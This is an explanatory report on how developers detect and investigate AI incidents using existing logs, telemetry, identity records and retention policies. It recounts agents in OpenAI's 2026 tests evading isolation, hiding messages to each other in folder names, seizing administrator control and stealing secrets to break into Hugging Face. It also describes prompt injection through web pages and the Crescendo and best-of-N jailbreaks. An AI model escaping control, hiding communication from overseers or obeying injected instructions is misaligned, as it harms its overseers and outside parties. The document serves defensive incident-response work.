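# Monitoring and incident response for deployed AI systems using existing logs and telemetry

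## What an AI incident is and which monitoring systems developers already run

Monitoring and incident response for deployed AI systems means detecting when a system has misbehaved or been misused, stopping the harm, finding out what happened and telling the people affected. Companies that offer AI models over the internet do much of this work with tools and processes they already have for other reasons: logs of customer requests, security alerts, filters for abusive content, complaint inboxes and on-call schedules for engineers. Software companies developed most of these before chatbots existed, to keep services running and intruders out, and the procedures for using them in an emergency come largely from cybersecurity.

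An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or failure causes harm or a serious risk of it. Some definitions exclude events that only risk harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could have caused such harm as an "AI hazard". This distinction suits policymakers who count events afterwards, but it suits on-call engineers poorly because they have to act before they know whether anyone was hurt.

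Cybersecurity uses the wider definition. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also includes violations, or imminent threats of violation, of acceptable use policies. A customer's breach of an AI developer's usage rules may therefore already count as an incident, although the guidance's examples are all conventional ones such as ransomware and phishing. The guidance defines an "event" as any observable occurrence on a computer, such as a login attempt, and an "adverse event" as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. Telling whether an adverse event is an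 incident often takes further analysis.

### Four kinds of incident

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, and it can happen even when the model works as its developer built it to. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for incident response at the most advanced AI developers, describes a hypothetical user who works with a model to design a dangerous new pathogen.

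Harmful or degraded model behaviour can occur without a malicious user. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. This category also includes less visible failures, such as answers that get worse after an update.

An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a shell or a browser, can also act outside its authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

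In a conventional security breach, the AI system is the target, and the model may behave normally throughout. In one general example from the NIST guidance, an attacker obtains administrator credentials at a software provider, putting its customers' data at risk. If the provider hosts a chatbot, that data may be users' conversations.

These kinds of incident overlap. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) as of security. For Hugging Face, it was an ordinary intrusion. The label still matters because it often determines whom the company calls. Microsoft warns in a post on its security blog that the usual scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability does not clearly cover a model that gives out dangerous instructions. A team with no category for such harm files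 it under "other", where it gets overlooked.

### Logs, metrics, traces, alerts and rotas

When a customer types a question into a chatbot, the server that receives it writes a log entry, which is a time-stamped record of that event. The entry might show that a particular account sent a request to a particular model at 14:02:07, that the request succeeded, and that the answer took three seconds. A busy service writes enormous numbers of these entries, and almost nobody reads them until something goes wrong.

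A metric is a number that a system measures repeatedly, such as requests per minute or the share of requests that fail. Metrics take little storage and are easy to graph, but they don't preserve individual cases. A graph can show that failures doubled at two o'clock, but not whose requests failed.

A question typed into the chatbot may pass through a service that checks the account, a content filter, the model, a search tool and a billing system, each of which writes its own log. A trace links the records of all the steps in one request, usually through an identifier passed along with it. An engineer can use the trace to see, for example, that the search tool caused a delay rather than the model. Traces matter more for agents, because one instruction from a person can set off a long run of tool calls.

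Telemetry is the data that running systems emit about themselves, and it consists of logs, metrics and traces. A transcript is the full record of a model's session, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A log entry, by contrast, may show that a conversation took place at 14:02 and how long it was without including any of its text.

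An alert is a message sent when telemetry meets a condition set in advance, for example that more than two per cent of requests have failed for five minutes. It goes to whoever is on call. The on-call rota is the schedule of which engineer must respond at any hour, and it commonly lists who comes next if the first does not answer. The engineer who responds starts with triage, which means judging whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

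### Five functions that already produce the data

At a typical developer, five functions collect data for their own purposes, and no single department owns all of it. Evidence of an AI incident may appear in the data from any of the five.

| Function | Question it exists to answer | Typical records | How an AI incident might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the service up and fast enough? | Error rates, response times, server load | An agent stuck in a loop sends a flood of requests |
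| Security | Is someone in our systems who should not be? | Logins, network traffic, file changes, running programs | An agent connects to a machine that its task does not involve |
| Abuse prevention | Is a customer breaking the rules? | Content-filter scores, flagged prompts, account bans | One account keeps asking for working malware |
| Product analytics | What do people use, and do they like it? | Feature use, ratings of answers | Bad ratings jump after a model update |
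| Customer support | What has gone wrong for this customer? | Complaints, tickets, emails | Several large clients report the same strange output |

One of the invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections* shows how the last two rows can help reveal a dangerous AI, though they seem the least promising places to look. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of requests to a model get answers unrelated to the question, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30 per cent. One copy of the model is hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power for its own task. A rise in answers that users mark as unsatisfactory, together with complaints from larger clients, exposes the problem.

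The scenario also shows how weak such a signal can be. People see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software processes the rest. Even if all of those people complained, their complaints would cover only 1.5 per cent of all requests in the first hour and 3 per cent at the peak. The imaginary company's automatic shutdown triggers at 3 per cent, so if that limit is a share of all responses, the shutdown would trigger only at the peak.

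Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, group monitoring by what one wants to know rather than by department. Their six categories cover whether the system still works as intended (functionality), whether the service is consistent (operational), whether its interactions with people are transparent and of good quality (human factors), whether it withstands attack and misuse (security), whether it follows the rules (compliance), and how it affects society at large (large-scale impacts). Reliability teams handle operational monitoring, and security and abuse teams share security monitoring. Analytics and support teams cover parts of functionality and human factors, mostly by accident. None of these five teams has compliance or large-scale impacts as its main job, so a harm could build up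 slowly across many users without triggering an alert in any system in the table.

### Existing systems and bespoke tooling

Existing systems are the logging, alerting and reporting that a company built before the incident for reliability, security, billing or abuse prevention. Bespoke tooling is monitoring or response software built specifically for AI incidents. The distinction depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. A safety classifier, a model that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited or dangerous content, is an existing system if the company installed it to enforce its usage policy, even though the classifier is itself AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of a model's written reasoning and actions, is bespoke when a developer adds it to catch misbehaving agents.

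Almost no developer relies only on bespoke AI monitors or only on ordinary infrastructure monitoring. Alerts from a bespoke monitor normally go to the same on-call rota that handles failed servers, and the engineer who responds opens the ordinary cloud logs to see which machine the agent was on. OpenAI's plans after July also combine the two. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists better alerting on its research infrastructure and a centralised incident response process alongside more chain-of-thought monitoring.

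The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that institutions draw on the staff, practices, policies and internal structures they already have for incidents outside AI. O'Brien and colleagues likewise want developers to extend their existing monitoring tools, and suggest that the security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock, could do this work. However, they know of no evidence that current tools would suffice for a range of potentially catastrophic scenarios. Rao and colleagues are more sceptical, saying that the automated monitoring software and machine-learning teams have built up since about 2008 covers only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

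These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the Forum is discussing people and procedures and the NIST report is about instruments. Microsoft makes the same distinction. It finds that clear command, containment before investigation and early escalation apply unchanged to AI, but it names observability as the first gap. Ordinary security telemetry covers network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. An AI incident may instead appear as odd patterns of output or a drift in classifier scores. Many organisations do not yet record these, so they may learn of an incident from social media. Microsoft sells security products and has an interest in the gap, but the NIST workshops provide similar evidence. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

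### The response cycle

An organisation that detects an incident needs to know which steps to take and in what order. For years the standard reference was NIST's guide of August 2012, which described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced it in April 2025. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat response as a separate job for a separate team. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams need to apply lessons before it ends.

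The current version has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards, and they continue whether or not anything has happened. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself, which involves finding and analysing a possible attack, acting on it, and restoring what it damaged. Continuous improvement sits between the two groups and incorporates lessons from every function at any time.

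In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a four-stage scheme for frontier AI, inspired by the 2012 guide. The scheme corresponds roughly to the newer guide as follows.

| O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) | What the developer does | Nearest current NIST functions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Models threats, sets triggers, decides who may restrict a model, agrees fallbacks with customers | Govern, Identify, Protect |
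| Monitoring and analysis | Gathers data, triages alerts, escalates the serious ones | Detect |
| Execution | Judges severity, alerts authorities, restricts the model, starts the fallbacks | Respond |
| Recovery and follow-up | Repairs and re-tests the model, restores service, informs customers, reviews what went wrong | Recover, with continuous improvement |

The AI scheme differs most from ordinary incident response in what responders act on. In an ordinary breach, they remove an intruder from a system they want to keep running. In an AI incident, they may have to restrict the company's own product. The proposal calls these restrictions deployment corrections, and they range from limits on a single user to full shutdown. Because any of them can break applications that customers have built on the model, the proposal includes fallbacks, such as an earlier model or a human operator, and makes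 the return of a repaired model a separate decision.

Recovery is also harder to confirm. A conventional responder replays the fault, patches the code and checks that the same input no longer causes the fault. Microsoft points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. One clean test therefore proves little, and the team has to keep monitoring after the fix. It uses days or weeks of telemetry to judge whether the system has recovered, so the reliability of that judgement depends on the quality of the telemetry.

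### Where the developer's view ends

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model, so that every request passes through its own servers, where it can record the request and refuse the next one. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy), other people run the model on their own machines, and any logs belong to them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. Models run elsewhere may still affect the developer of a hosted model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, users of a leaked model develop attacks that get past the filters of a different company's hosted model. That company's logs record the attacks but not how they were developed.

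A partner or cloud provider may run the model on the developer's behalf, and many people reach a model through another firm's application. The developer then sees that firm's account but may not see who is using the application. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 edition of an index of transparency among AI developers, write that a developer knows how people use its model only if the firm that deploys it monitors that use, or gets the information from its own customers, and passes it on.

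Much of the best public evidence comes from internal deployment, the use of models inside the developer's own organisation, including research and testing. This skews the evidence, because conditions there differ from those in public products. The July models ran under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's own account of something that did not happen. An internal test may lack the filters that surround a public product. But the developer controls the machines and has no customer's privacy to protect, so its investigators can probably read far more of the record than they could after an incident in a customer's account.

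## What existing logs record about an AI system, and what they leave out

Each system that logs a chatbot message keeps only the data needed for its function. For example, billing staff need to know how much text a customer sent, but not whether the answer was true. The table below lists the main types of record, with typical entries that vary between companies. An API (application programming interface) lets other software call the model, and the API gateway is the server that admits those calls. Models process text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and developers charge by the token.

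| Record | Typical entry | Incident question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, billing and API gateway logs | Account, time, caller's network address, status code, duration, amount charged | Who used the service, when and how much? | What the person asked and what the model answered |
| Model request logs | Request and conversation identifiers, model version, settings, token counts | Which model produced this answer, and in which conversation? | The text, unless the company has chosen to store it |
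| Safety classifier scores | A score per category of prohibited content, the threshold, the action taken | Did the text resemble something the company prohibits? | Harm that depends on context, such as a harmless letter sent to the wrong person |
| Agent transcripts and tool-call traces | Inputs, outputs, each tool call with its arguments and result | What did the agent do, and in what order? | What happened outside the recorded tools |
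| Identity and cloud audit logs | Which credential did what to which file or server, and whether the system allowed it | Which credential opened this file or created this account? | Which agent or person used a shared credential, and why |
| Network and host sensors | Connections, data volumes, programs started, privileges gained | Did the agent reach a machine outside its task? | The content of encrypted traffic, or the purpose of ordinary traffic |
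| User reports and support tickets | A complaint, an account, a time, perhaps a screenshot | What harm did a person notice? | The cause, and any harm that nobody noticed |

### Why a harmful answer can look healthy

A web server attaches a three-digit status code to each response, such as 200 for success or 500 for a server failure. Reliability teams count these codes and measure response times to check whether the service is responding promptly. An answer containing another customer's address gets the same 200 code as a correct answer and arrives just as promptly, so these measurements don't distinguish the two.

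*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) describes an attacker who manipulates a company's chatbot into revealing another user's data. At the network level, the attack looks like an ordinary API call that returned a 200 (success) code. A security team's usual detectors may miss it because it needs no malware, stolen password or break-in.

In agent systems, a failure can span several steps that each work normally. In a scenario from Microsoft, an email agent delegates a web search to a research agent. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes them back, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No alert fires because every component works as designed.

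The records of OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 contain a similar case. Agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages, by writing them into folder names. OpenAI's technical report dates the first confirmed message after a rebuild of the store to 8 July, when a request to create a folder returned 201, the code for a successful creation. The code did not show whether the folder name contained a message.

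Reliability monitoring did help once. Late on 4 July, before the rebuild, heavy agent activity made the store unavailable, and responders investigating the outage found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. If the agents had not overloaded it, the compromise might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Microsoft recommends adding metrics better suited to AI systems, such as token use, the number of turns an agent takes and the volume of material it retrieves. These would help detect an agent stuck in a loop or an account whose usage suddenly rises to ten times its normal level. They would help less in the email scenario, where a single forwarded message might barely change the totals.

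### Model request logs and the missing text

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, so that one company's tools can read another's data. Its format for AI systems is a good guide to what a model request log contains. A span is the record of one step in a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every span for a model request to include the type of operation, such as a chat, and the provider of the model. Nothing else is required in every case, but the software should add the requested model and a conversation identifier if it has them. The document also recommends recording an identifier for the response, the model that produced it, the token counts and the reason the response ended.

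The requested model and the responding model have separate fields because they can differ. A customer's software may request "gpt-4" and receive an answer from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. If complaints began after an update, the incident responder needs the responding model's name. The provider field is less reliable. Several companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so the logging software may record only a best guess at the provider.

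None of these fields contains the conversation. OpenTelemetry treats instructions, user messages and outputs as sensitive and often large, and it tells software makers not to capture them by default. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. An application developer has three options:

- Record no text, which is the default.
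- Put the text in the span itself, which suits test systems where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met.
- Store the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

The third option is probably the best for investigations, but the April 2026 version of the specification still listed a common format for the reference as future work, so each company had to devise its own. Many companies also sample their traces, keeping only a fraction to save money. Under OpenTelemetry's specification, the software should upload the text whether or not it keeps the trace, so an investigator may find a conversation with no record of the steps that produced it.

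Microsoft advises companies to log prompts and responses, since these are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack and can show when an agent begins to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It also recommends OpenTelemetry's conventions, which don't record prompts and responses by default. A company that adopts the conventions without changing this default may not notice the omission until its first incident.

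The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests two compromises between storing the full text and storing none: redacting personal details, or storing a hash of the prompt with the time, user and model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Investigators can use it to check whether anyone sent a prompt they already have, but they can't recover the text from it. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so this method finds exact copies of a known attack but misses reworded ones. Even where a company stores the full text, deletion schedules and access rules limit what responders can read.

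### Safety classifier scores

A classifier's log entry might show that a message scored 0.91 for instructions on making weapons, that the threshold was 0.80, and that the system blocked the answer. If the company keeps scores but not text, this entry may be the only evidence left of what the conversation was about. Scores are also easy to count, so a team can see whether one account has produced fifty high scores in a day.

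A low score means only that the text did not resemble the prohibited content the classifier was trained to find. If an agent sends a medical report to a stranger, the score will probably be near zero, because medical reports are not prohibited content and the harm depends on who received the report.

Microsoft cites a technique called Crescendo, in which a conversation escalates slowly and each message looks harmless until the model produces something it should have refused. A classifier that scores messages one at a time may give low scores to all but the last. The scores are more informative when read in order, which requires a conversation identifier.

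Scores also can't be interpreted without a record of which system produced them. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names, includes fields for the results of automated evaluators: the name of the test, a number, a readable label and an explanation. It warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. Log entries for safety classifier scores should likewise include the classifier's version, because if a company replaces its classifier during an incident, the average score may jump even if the AI system's behaviour hasn't changed.

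### Agent transcripts and tool-call traces

For an agent, the most useful record is usually the sequence of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides for a record, called a span, of each agent run, with the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and the data source it used. A separate span for each tool call gives the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

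Recording a tool call's arguments and results is optional and off by default, for the same privacy reasons as recording the conversation text. If an agent emails a file, the default log entry shows that it called the email tool and that the call succeeded, but it omits the recipient and the file name because those are arguments.

The Isle of Man centre recommends recording each call's parameters and target system, whether a person approved it, whether it succeeded and how much data it returned. The amount of data takes little space to store and doesn't reveal the content. If a customer lookup normally returns a few kilobytes and one call returns 200 megabytes, a responder has good reason to look closer.

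Some tool calls run outside the developer's systems. With what OpenTelemetry calls a "function" tool, the model generates the parameters and the customer's software runs the tool. The developer's log then records the call the model generated, but any record of what ran is in the customer's log.

Investigators also need to know where the model's input came from. The user's question may be only a small part of that input, which can also include standing instructions, earlier messages, tool results and web pages. Microsoft advises companies to record which of these went into each run, where each came from and what level of trust the system assigned it. In its email scenario, a transcript that merged these inputs into one block of text would contain the hidden instruction but might not show that it came from a stranger's web page.

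A trace shows what an agent did but not everything it could have done. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that responders should also ask which documents a compromised session could have retrieved and which tools it could have called. Answering these questions requires a record of the agent's permissions at the time of the session, because someone may have tightened them since.

### Identity, network and host records

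Cloud providers and identity systems log administrative actions, such as creating an account, reading a protected file or changing a permission. These logs, like the data from network and host sensors, exist whether or not anyone has set up logging for the AI system itself. They are therefore most useful when an agent acts outside the tools its developer gave it.

All the early alerts that OpenAI's technical report describes came from conventional security and reliability monitoring, and none required anyone to read what a model had written. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points in turn. Reliability monitoring caught an outage in July, and on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual calls to the system that manages identities.

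However, many research workloads shared a credential for the package store by design, so an identity record under that credential showed that one of them had made a request, but not which one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Its later plans include consistent monitoring of identity, network and administrative activity across its research environments, and more sensors on individual machines to detect agents that gain extra privileges. These plans suggest that coverage had been uneven.

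These records should also include changes to the AI system, because a responder will want to know what changed shortly before an agent began to misbehave. The Isle of Man centre lists changes to plugins, permissions, model versions and safety rules, as well as the replacement of access keys.

### User reports and support tickets

A complaint may be the only record that describes how the harm affected a person. A customer can explain that a refund went to the wrong account or that an answer frightened a child, and can often supply a screenshot of text that the company did not keep. Microsoft lists a spike in user reports among the signals of AI incidents.

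Support tickets are poor evidence of timing and scale. The timestamp shows when the customer wrote in, which may be days after the event. People also report only what they can see. A customer who receives someone else's file may complain, but the file's owner usually doesn't know it was shared.

### Joining the records

No single layer records everything that happened, so investigators have to match entries across systems using identifiers that appear in more than one log. Each identifier links different entries.

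A request identifier links the gateway entry, the model's answer, the classifier score and the tool calls into one trace only if every service passes it on. If the search tool drops the identifier, the search still appears in that tool's log, but nothing connects it to the customer who prompted it.

A session or conversation identifier links successive messages. Without it, fifty messages that lead step by step to a harmful answer look like unrelated requests. Software that stores conversation history can usually supply the identifier automatically, but according to OpenTelemetry, application developers who manage the history themselves may have to add it. Microsoft argues that the link should last as long as the system's memory. If an agent acts today on something it stored last week, an identifier that restarts with each chat won't connect the action to its cause.

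An account identifier links a customer's sessions, so a company can find other activity by the same person. It can't distinguish between people who share an account, as the users of another firm's application often do. Recorded model and agent versions let a team connect an incident to an update. If the log contains only a general product name, the team can't separate answers given before the update from those given after it.

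Accurate clocks matter most when identifiers are missing, because investigators can then match entries only by time. Computer clocks drift, so companies synchronise them against a common reference. If the file store's clock runs four seconds slow, a file that an agent opened just after a customer's request will appear to have been opened before it, and an investigator may wrongly rule out the request as the cause. Time zones can cause larger errors of the same kind, so incident timelines, including OpenAI's, commonly use coordinated universal time (UTC).

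Companies can also match their records when their systems were not designed to share identifiers. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. From these three matches, the companies could tell that they were probably investigating the same incident, which neither could have established from its own logs alone.

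### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

Records are easier to join if every system uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt to standardize those names. They cover model requests, document retrieval, agents, tool calls, evaluation results and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools.

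The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI systems are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's blog, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the provider name field, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They kept the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that produces this telemetry, but openly acknowledges how unfinished the conventions are.

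Renamed fields can mislead an investigator because a search for the new name finds nothing in older records and produces no error. Under the project's transition rules, software that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep using that version until its user opts in to the newer format. Two services at the same company may therefore record the provider under different names, and a search for only one name will miss the other service's records.

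Some software doesn't use the standard field names. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the web-hosting company Vercel's forum, describes a Vercel toolkit that records prompts under its own field names, so other companies' monitoring tools need an adapter to find them.

Even a finished standard would only settle what fields are called. Wang notes that an agent's steps are recorded only if the application or its framework produces the records, and that these records don't expose the model's private reasoning. Adopting the conventions now still makes sense because fewer tools can read a private format. But a company should note which version each service uses and check before an incident that a search finds records from every service.

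### An invented example: the wrong file

In this invented example, an insurance company runs a customer-service agent on a model it hosts itself. The company records tool arguments but not the text of conversations. On 3 March, Maria Lund asks the agent for a copy of her claim report. The agent searches the company's files, finds two reports under similar names and emails her the one that belongs to Marie Lund, a different customer.

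| Record | Entry | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and billing | 10:14:05, account 310, request 9001, status 200, 6 seconds, 1,900 tokens | A normal request |
| Model request log | Request 9001, session 88, agent version 14, answer ended normally | A completed answer |
| Safety classifier | Request 9001, highest score 0.02, threshold 0.80, passed | Nothing prohibited |
| Tool-call trace | Request 9001: search for "Lund claim report" returned files 5521 and 6108; email tool sent file 6108 to the address for account 310; both calls succeeded | The agent found a file and sent it to the customer who asked |
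| Cloud audit log | 10:14:08, the agent's service account read file 6108, owner account 742, access allowed | A permitted read |
| Network and host | The agent's server sent 2 megabytes to the company's mail server; no unusual programs | Ordinary email |
| Support ticket | 4 March, 09:30, account 310: "You sent me someone else's medical details" | Something went wrong, at an unknown time and for an unknown reason |

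Apart from the ticket, every entry looks normal. An investigator can use the account number and date in the ticket to find session 88 and request 9001. The tool-call trace for that request shows which file the agent sent and to whom, but not who owns the file. The audit log identifies the owner, but it recorded only that the agent's service account read a file it had permission to read, so the recipient is missing. The investigator needs both entries, matched by the file number, to establish that account 742's report went to account 310.

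Joining the records also lets a team identify Marie Lund, the person the company most needs to tell. She never contacted the agent, so she doesn't appear in the gateway log, the request log or the ticket, and the team would miss her if it looked only for participants in the conversation.

The team can then look for other cases by comparing the file's owner with the recipient for every email the agent has sent. Suppose it finds eleven more mismatches, all since version 14 went live on 1 March, and none in the previous month under version 13. That is strong evidence that the update caused the mismatches, but the company may also have imported a batch of badly labelled files on the same day, and the team would have to check the record of changes to find out.

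If the company had left logging of tool arguments switched off, the trace would have shown that the search and the email succeeded, but not the file number or the recipient. The team would have had to guess from timing alone which file the service account read for this request. If the agent was handling thirty conversations at once and the file store's clock was off by two seconds, several files would have matched the request's timing.

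Even with all seven records, the team can't tell whether Maria Lund asked for her own report and received the wrong one, which would be a model failure, or gave the other woman's name to get that woman's report, which would be misuse. The model wrote the search words, which fit both explanations, and the company didn't store what Lund typed. Her complaint makes a model failure much more likely, because someone who had tricked the agent would have little reason to report it, but the team is basing that on a judgement about people, not on the logs.

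## How long records are kept and who may read them

The searches in the insurance example work only if the records still exist and the investigators are allowed to open them. A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it, usually with an automatic job. An investigator who searches after that period can't tell from an empty result whether the record was deleted or the event never happened.

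### Ninety days at OpenAI

According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents in OpenAI's research environment wrote their first unexpected file to the company's package store at 07:59 UTC on 20 April 2026. The alert that led to the full response came 90 days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July.

OpenAI does not say in the report how long it keeps logs from these internal runs. Under a hypothetical rule that deleted every record after 30 days, the oldest record on 19 July would have dated from 19 June, and the first 60 days of records would have been gone. The lost records would have included those from 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the store; 12 May, when another agent left the first message asking for a missing file; and 26 May, when agents got onto the internet through the store.

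Under a 30-day rule, investigators would still have had the records of the July break-in, but they would have struggled to explain where the agents' habits came from. The research model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when agents were already leaving each other messages, and the rule would have erased most of the evidence from those weeks.

The number of records lost depends on both the retention rule and when the investigation starts. OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to start, and at each one they would have lost fewer records under the same hypothetical rule.

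| Possible start of a full investigation | What staff had noticed | Oldest surviving record | Days lost since 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | 26 April | 6 |
| 27 June | A port sweep | 28 May | 38 |
| 5 July | The package store's outage | 5 June | 46 |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to the identity system | 19 June | 60 |

Even a 90-day rule would have deleted the first file's record about four hours before the July alert. Deletion also continues during an investigation. If nobody had suspended the 30-day rule, the records from 26 June, when agents took administrator control of the store, would have expired on 26 July, a week after the alert. The last records of the break-in would have expired on 12 August.

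OpenAI evidently kept much more than this. It preserved the store's contents on 5 July before rebuilding it. Files normally carry their own dates, so the April date may have come from the files rather than from a log. OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning from millions of past training and evaluation runs. Those were internal records with no customer's privacy at stake, whereas a developer investigating customer traffic has far less to search.

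### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete the text of API requests within about 30 days. The table summarises OpenAI's current API terms and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (consumer plans) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (business customers).

| Customer | Ordinary text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days of the user deleting the chat | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; 5 years for feedback; flagged chats as below |
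| Anthropic, API | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years if a safety classifier flags it, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored after processing | 30 days for the most capable models, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm |
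| OpenAI, zero retention | Left out of abuse-monitoring logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review |

Zero retention is a contract option for approved organisations, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's consumer plans from it.

Terms that let a provider keep text for "up to 30 days" protect customers from longer storage, but the provider may delete the text sooner, so investigators can't rely on it still being there on day 29. Anthropic's terms for its most capable models are more useful to responders because Anthropic keeps that text for at least 30 days.

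A single company may also apply several retention periods to the same customer. OpenAI separates abuse-monitoring logs from application state, its term for the data a feature must store to work. It keeps both until someone deletes them for the part of its API that manages conversations, and keeps neither for audio transcription. If a customer with zero retention uses a feature that the option doesn't cover, OpenAI may still store application state. Similarly, Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps session transcripts, which zero retention doesn't cover, until the customer deletes them. An investigator who assumes that "zero retention" means no records could therefore overlook a complete transcript.

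Keeping flagged sessions longer is a sensible compromise for harms that classifiers can detect. Most customers' text is still deleted on schedule, and investigators can go back two years on flagged sessions. But the classifier has to flag the problem within the first 30 days. In the insurance example, the classifier scored the misdirected medical report at 0.02, so under terms like Anthropic's the company would have deleted that conversation along with the harmless ones. After two years, even a flagged session may be reduced to its scores, which can show that someone's prompts looked like an attempt to write malware but not whether the attempt worked.

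### The dispute over zero retention in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero retention for everything else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A classifier that processes one request at a time and then discards it can't count the variations. Stolen customer credentials are similarly hard to detect because the thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the owner's usual traffic.

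This is a strong argument for keeping some history, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right amount. A patient attacker can spread a campaign over months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but gives no count of cases that a 30-day window caught and a shorter one would have missed.

Customers had several reasons to object. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may see. If another company stores such data, they may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that storing the data would breach the EU's General Data Protection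 Regulation (GDPR). The claim about the GDPR is too broad, because the regulation sets no general limit in days and instead requires a company to keep personal data no longer than its purpose needs. A developer can argue that it needs to keep data for 30 days to detect attacks, but would find it harder to justify keeping everyone's conversations for five years in case one of them matters.

Stored text can also leak or be stolen from a company's servers until the company deletes it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the service that OpenAI uses to protect them. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data, but the episode is a reason not to assume that an internal archive will stay secure.

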